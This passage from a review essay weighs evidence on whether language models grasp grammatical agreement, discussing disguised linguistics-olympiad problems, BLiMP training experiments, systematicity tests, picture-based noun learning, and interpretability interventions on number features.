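Replacing letters at random could destroy the pattern that a problem is about. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*, with two more forms for the other four vowels. The disguise can therefore swap one pair of vowels for another but must not split a pair. Experts wrote such rules for every problem, and a program used them to generate up to six disguised versions of each.

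The best models' scores fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48% on the disguised ones, and GPT-5 ranked first. For some well-known languages (Japanese, Finnish and Italian), the fall was nearly 60 points. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the disguised ones. The models had clearly used some prior knowledge of the languages.

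But strange spelling can also make a problem harder in itself. To measure this, the team gave each of 172 people either the original or a disguised version of one of six easier problems. The disguise lowered people's scores by about 6 percentage points, and lowered reasoning models' scores on the same problems by about the same amount. The strange spelling could therefore explain those models' whole drop on the easier problems, but not the much larger drops on problems in well-known languages.

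Some of the reasoning was sound. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, identified that verb prefixes agreed with the subject, with *si-* for "they". In another small experiment, Khouja and colleagues gave four models an expert's explanation of how to solve two disguised problems. The average score rose from 66% to 76%, which is further evidence that models can use explanations.

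Success also varied between disguised versions of the same question, even though every version requires the same reasoning. GPT-5's score falls from 48% to 29% if only the version it answered worst counts for each question. A test of agreement that uses a single set of invented words could therefore give a very different result with another set.

Newer models do much better on problems of this kind. *The IOL-AI Challenge*, by Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, reports an open competition on unseen problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The olympiad's official jury graded the solutions, and one frontier model scored high enough for a gold medal. This shows that a current model can work out unfamiliar grammars from small sets of examples, though it doesn't show how well the model handles agreement in particular. Camlang's scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025,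 so the best models of late 2026 could well come much closer to the student's 87%.

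## What the scores show about grammatical competence

Linguists, following Noam Chomsky (1965), distinguish competence, which is knowing a rule, from performance, which is applying it on a particular occasion. A tired English speaker who says "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" still knows that the verb should be "are". Test scores measure only performance, so researchers have to infer competence from them. They can be wrong to conclude from a low score that a model lacks a rule, or from a high score that it has one.

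Agreement requires a model to identify the controller's feature, such as whether "keys" is plural, and to find the right controller among the other nouns.

### From a low score to a missing rule

Sometimes the form of the question lowers the score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length and limits on output among the things that can affect a model's performance. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) describes a dispute over asking models directly whether sentences are grammatical. In 2023, Dentella and colleagues used this method and found that models did little better than chance and tended to answer "yes". Hu and Levy replied that such questions also test whether a model can follow instructions. When researchers compared the probabilities of sentences instead, the models agreed much better with human judgments.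 In 2025, Song and colleagues used both methods on the same minimal pairs and found that chat models had grammatical knowledge that their answers did not show.

Long prompts and long answers create further opportunities for error. A model that can make a verb agree can still copy the wrong stem from a dictionary of 8,000 words, and exact-match scoring then gives no credit for the correct ending. Models may also reason less as the task gets longer, as they seemed to do in RELIC. A fault in the test may even account for much of the drop in Petty and colleagues' agreement experiment.

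People and models often prepare differently, too. Citing Lampinen's 2024 comparison of people and models on nested sentences, *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people may receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models get no examples. Time also matters. The student who scored 87% on Camlang worked for nearly nine hours, which few people would do for an ordinary experiment.

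A model may also have had too few examples of a construction. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested this with BLiMP, a set of English minimal pairs that covers 67 grammatical patterns. They trained GPT-2-small on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine patterns on which it scored below 50%. For each pattern, they trained a new network on the same amount of text but replaced 1% of it with synthetic documents. These contained about 3,000 sentences with the missing construction. Four of the nine results were:

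| Example of the pattern | Web text only | With 1% targeted text |
|---|---|---|
| "Only the guests that Ann has invited have ever complained" | 20.9% | 69.4% |
| "It's himself that Tom admires" | 37.2% | 78.9% |
| "Has Tom ever complained?" | 30.8% | 44.2% |
| "The women who thanked Tom praised themselves" | 49.0% | 46.0% |

Accuracy rose on eight of the nine patterns, and the same amount of untargeted synthetic text produced no comparable gains. About 30 example sentences raised the small network's score on the pattern in "It's himself that Tom admires" to 72.3%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6% on the same pattern.

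Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that a shortage of data was the main obstacle for all eight patterns. That is a little too strong, because only four ended up clearly above 50%. The added sentences also followed templates that matched the test, so a network could have improved by learning the template rather than a more general rule. Still, the result shows that a low score can reflect the training text and not a limit on what this type of network can learn. The original network may have lacked the rule, but it could have learned more with better data.

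The one pattern that did not improve is the most similar to agreement when an attractor is present, because "themselves" has to match "women" even though "Tom" is nearer. None of the added text targeted subject–verb agreement. On BLiMP's four sets of subject–verb pairs without attractors, the original network scored between 84% and 90%. With an attractor in a relative clause, it scored about 60%, and the networks with added text scored between 53% and 60%. More examples of this construction might help, but the experiment did not include them.

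These objections don't excuse every failure. The rule that a verb matches its subject applies whether a language has 20 nouns or 8,000. If a model follows the rule with 20 nouns but not with 8,000, one could reply that the model never had a fully general rule.

A model may fail a larger task even if it has learned the general rule, because the task can also strain some other ability. Similarly, a calculator that can't display a 20-digit answer may still multiply by a perfectly general method. The pattern of errors is more informative than the score. If a model has the rule but sometimes misapplies it, its errors should be scattered and should become rarer when the dictionary is easier to search, whereas errors from a shortcut should cluster where the shortcut fails.

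Marvin and Linzen's LSTM showed the second pattern, doing far worse when a singular noun followed a plural subject. GPT-5's errors with large dictionaries look more like the first pattern. When both languages had the same word order, it sometimes chose the wrong words but never put the right words in the wrong order. Its decline in that experiment is therefore poor evidence that it lacked the structural rules. To judge agreement the same way, we would need to know which endings were wrong and which nouns were nearby, but Petty and colleagues did not publish this.

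### From a high score to a general rule

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain an important property of human thought, which they called systematicity. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and a theory of the mind should explain why.

This is easy to explain in a system that works with symbols. The system represents the first sentence as a relation with three places, I(a, b, c), and can put the same people in different places to get I(b, c, a). A neural network doesn't have to represent Ann, Bill and the relation separately, so it could handle one sentence and not the other.

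Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could memorise all four and score 100% on any test. But the memorised list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows exactly those four, whereas the rule "R can join any two terms" would. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) also stresses that systematicity in this sense is a property of how a mind represents sentences, so behaviour alone can't establish it. Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't deny that networks could behave systematically. As *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains, they accepted that a network might implement a symbolic system.

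In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that they had met the challenge. They trained a transformer on many small invented languages in which nonsense words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them. The network received a few words and phrases with their meanings, then had to interpret a new phrase. Lake and Baroni's main test used a grammar with three operations (shown here with English words in place of the nonsense ones):

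| Operation | Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two sides | red after blue | blue, red |
| Repeat three times | red thrice | red, red, red |
| Put one colour around another | red surround blue | red, blue, red |

One colour word appeared in the examples only by itself. The new phrase combined it with the operations, much as a test of agreement might pair a known noun with a verb it has never appeared with.

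Goodale and Mascarenhas took the best version of the network, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic, and changed this test in three ways.

The first test kept the examples and changed only the phrase to interpret. Of 100 random phrases, the network got 51 right with every assignment of words to colours, 24 with only some assignments and 25 with none. One of the phrases was "red surround blue after blue thrice", where "blue" is the colour that appeared only by itself in the examples. The network gave the intended meaning, "blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red", 46% of the time, or 70% if another way of grouping the words also counts as correct. Yet it could interpret "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which has the same structure.

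Accuracy on the same phrase ranged from 16% when yellow was the colour that appeared only by itself to 62% when it was green, although the choice of colour should have made no difference. Presenting the examples in a different order raised these scores to 41% and 73%, another sign that performance depended on irrelevant details.

The third change was to the grammar itself, where Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "thrice" with other numbers of repetitions. In training, the result of an operation had always contained between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in this range, though less accurately for higher numbers, but it couldn't learn to repeat a colour nine times or just once. It couldn't copy an answer of either length even when the answer was in the prompt. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operations of length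 four, it couldn't reliably produce results of that length either.

The failure with a single repetition is the hardest to explain as a performance error. One disc takes less memory than three, so it should be easier for a network with a general rule for repetition. The failure at nine repetitions would be much weaker evidence by itself, because longer answers leave more room for error.

These results seriously undermine the claim that this network is systematic, but they are weaker evidence about large language models. The network was small, and Lake and Baroni built it for this one task. The only large language model result Goodale and Mascarenhas mention is GPT-4's 58% on the original task, and GPT-4 is now far out of date. They didn't test people on the new phrases, though they expect people would do better. Their broader conclusion, that current networks without special constraints neither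 behave systematically nor explain why minds do, goes well beyond the network they tested.

The experiment shows why an average score for agreement can mislead. A model that scores 90% could be making occasional mistakes with every noun, or it could be always right with 90 out of 100 nouns and always wrong with the other ten. We would expect only the first pattern from a model that applies a general rule with occasional slips. An experimenter can tell the two apart by reporting accuracy for each noun and verb, and by repeating the test with different invented words.

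### Learning a noun's number from pictures

A new noun usually comes with clues to its number, such as "these", "are" and the *-s* in "These blickets are broken". A model could later choose the right verb by relying on how such words tend to occur together in text. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, removed these clues and showed the noun's number in a picture instead.

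Studdiford and Misra used the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts images as well as text. They added two new words to its vocabulary, called *wug* and *wugs* here. The model received each word as a single unit, so it had no access to the *-s*. They started the new words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them in the model) near the average embedding of 28 singular nouns and their plurals, so that neither word began as singular or plural. They then trained these two embeddings and left the rest of the model unchanged.

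The pictures for *wug* showed one creature, and those for *wugs* showed two. The captions, such as "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs", differed only in the noun, with no verb or determiner that revealed the number. For comparison, Studdiford and Misra also trained models on the words without pictures, using phrases such as "one wug" and "several wugs".

The test consisted of 2,800 minimal pairs with up to three attractors, such as "The tiny wug near the lamps jumps" and the same sentence with "jump". Over 50 training runs, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 74.4% on words it had learned from pictures, compared with 67.4% with pictures of a different creature and 69.5% with plain pink blobs. Attractors lowered both models' accuracy, but even with three attractors it stayed above the 50% expected from guessing. Both models did better with real nouns.

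The model had never seen either new word with a verb that revealed its number, so memorised noun–verb pairs can't explain this result. It must have connected "two creatures" to something it already associated with plural verbs. This is good evidence for a general category of plural nouns that can include new words. But the model scored only 74%, so it did not apply the category reliably.

The training method may have made the connection easier. Qwen3-VL uses the same embedding to read a word and to produce it. Learning to produce *wugs* when a picture shows two creatures would push the word's embedding towards those of other plural nouns, which would also change how the model reads the word. Studdiford and Misra suggest testing models that keep the two embeddings separate. They also acknowledge testing only English and two fairly small models from one family.

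### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for the rule inside a model. *XCOMPS* (2025) ranks internal activity as the evidence closest to competence, followed by probabilities and then answers to questions. But internal activity isn't necessarily better evidence, because a model's internal state may contain information about number that the model never uses to choose a verb. To find out whether the model uses it, an experimenter has to change the internal state and see whether the choice of verb changes too.

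In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) switched off parts of seven open models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 patterns, they found the 1% of units (individual numbers in the model's internal state) whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on the same pattern by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for a random 1%. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma 3.

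Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared the units for different patterns. Subject–verb agreement shared more units with the other kinds of agreement, as in "these dogs" and "the girl saw herself", than with patterns that do not involve agreement. The overlap was between 15% and 23% across the three kinds of agreement, compared with 6% to 8% for other patterns. Randomly chosen units would overlap by about 1%. They found similar groupings in Russian and Chinese, although not for every kind of agreement.

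The overlap suggests that models treat agreement partly as a single category. But the agreement units also overlapped by 13% with units that responded when a noun or verb was swapped for one that changed the sentence's meaning without changing its grammar. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to odd sentences in general. Switching units off showed only that they mattered for the pattern used to find them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that further interventions are needed to show how much the shared units contribute to agreement.

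Swapping a value gives more precise evidence than switching it off, because the experimenter can predict which way the verb should change. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that translate a model's internal state into a short list of active features. They compared sentences such as "The dog in the park…" and "The dogs in the park…", took the value of one feature on the subject noun in one sentence, and put it into the other. They then measured the change in the model's preference for singular or plural forms across 367 verbs:

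effect = (preference after swap − original preference) / (preference in other sentence − original preference).

An effect of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and 1 means that the model treated the singular subject as plural, or the reverse. The most important feature in each of two larger models had these effects:

| Position of the subject | Gemma 2 (2 billion), to singular | To plural | Llama 3.1 (8 billion), to singular | To plural |
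|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the verb | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Before a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Before a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

The same feature, one out of thousands, therefore controlled much of the choice in all three kinds of sentence. This would be hard to explain if the models had stored each noun–verb pair separately. The effect was smaller when other words came between subject and verb, so other features must also have been involved.

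The features that Solinsky and Pakhomov identified almost all marked plural nouns. They conclude that these models treat the singular as the default and mark only the plural. In Pythia-70M, the small model they studied in most detail, a plural subject affected the verb mainly by suppressing a feature that otherwise favoured singular verbs. Information about number passed from the subject to the last word before the verb, either directly or through the word right after the subject.

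Pythia-70M also had several plural features. One was strongest on words for people, such as "women" and "children", and another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "tables". Its representation of number was therefore partly general and partly tied to groups of nouns. The two larger models had fewer such features and relied more on a single one.

A successful intervention shows that a feature can affect the verb, but not that the model normally uses it that way. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they turned it up. In normal use, however, it followed the number of the noun inside a relative clause, and the model didn't use it to match a verb after the clause to the main subject. Researchers therefore also have to check when a feature is active without intervention.

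Studdiford and Misra used four methods to locate the parts of Qwen3-VL that controlled agreement with real nouns, before adding the new nouns *wug* and *wugs*. Changing those parts also changed the verbs that the model preferred after the new nouns. They found no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text. During training, the embedding of *wug* moved towards those of real singular nouns, and the embedding of *wugs* moved towards those of real plurals.

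Together, these experiments are good evidence that some language models have a general representation of number and use it to choose verbs. They provide less evidence about how models find the right subject, which agreement also requires. Swapping the main number feature in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 had less effect when other words separated the subject from the verb, and Studdiford and Misra's interventions also had less effect, on average, as they added attractors. The models had also learned their grammar from natural text, and a model that reads an unfamiliar agreement rule in its prompt may apply it differently.

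### New words in familiar languages

A model's exposure to a language can matter more than the complexity of the grammar. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, tested six models and 160 people on invented nouns in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, with 30 nouns in each language. A typical question described one "sottle" turning up in a garden and then a second, and asked for the word for the two of them, which was "sottles". This tests plural endings rather than agreement, but it also requires a learner to apply a rule to new words.

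People averaged between 84.8% in English and 95.7% in Spanish. Except for BERT, an older model that failed almost completely, the models did about as well as people overall. Four of them got every Spanish word right. The order of the languages was:

| Measure | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy, highest first | Spanish | English | Greek | Catalan |
| Number of speakers, largest first | English | Spanish | Greek | Catalan |
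| Grammatical complexity, simplest first | English | Spanish | Catalan | Greek |

Pantelidou and colleagues found that the number of speakers predicted accuracy better than complexity did. They tested only four languages, and this finding depends heavily on Greek and Catalan, the only pair that speaker numbers and complexity rank differently. The difference in the models' accuracy between those two languages was not statistically significant. Some of the Catalan errors were also spelling mistakes, such as *fronjes* for *fronges*, which people made too. The number of speakers is also only a rough guide to the amount of training text. As Pantelidou and colleagues note, Swahili has far more speakers than Basque but only about a sixth as many Wikipedia articles.

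The general finding is still plausible, because MultiBLiMP also found higher accuracy in languages that are more common on the web. The finding helps explain why a model may do well in a complicated natural language and badly in a simple invented one. The noun "sottle" is new to a model, but the model has seen the English plural *-s* on thousands of other nouns. In a language like Petty and colleagues', the endings are as new as the stems, and the model has only the prompt to learn them from. Scores on such a language can't predict how well the model would do in Spanish, and a model that forms Spanish plurals well may still be unable to learn an unfamiliar system of noun classes.

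Pantelidou and colleagues go further and conclude that the models resemble human competence only superficially. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) concludes more modestly from MultiBLiMP that data mainly drives grammatical competence in models. The modest conclusion is better supported, because a model that needs a lot of text to learn a rule may still have learned it. People also need to hear a language before they can speak it. The amount of training data can't show what a model has learned, so researchers need tests on new words and structures or evidence from inside the model.
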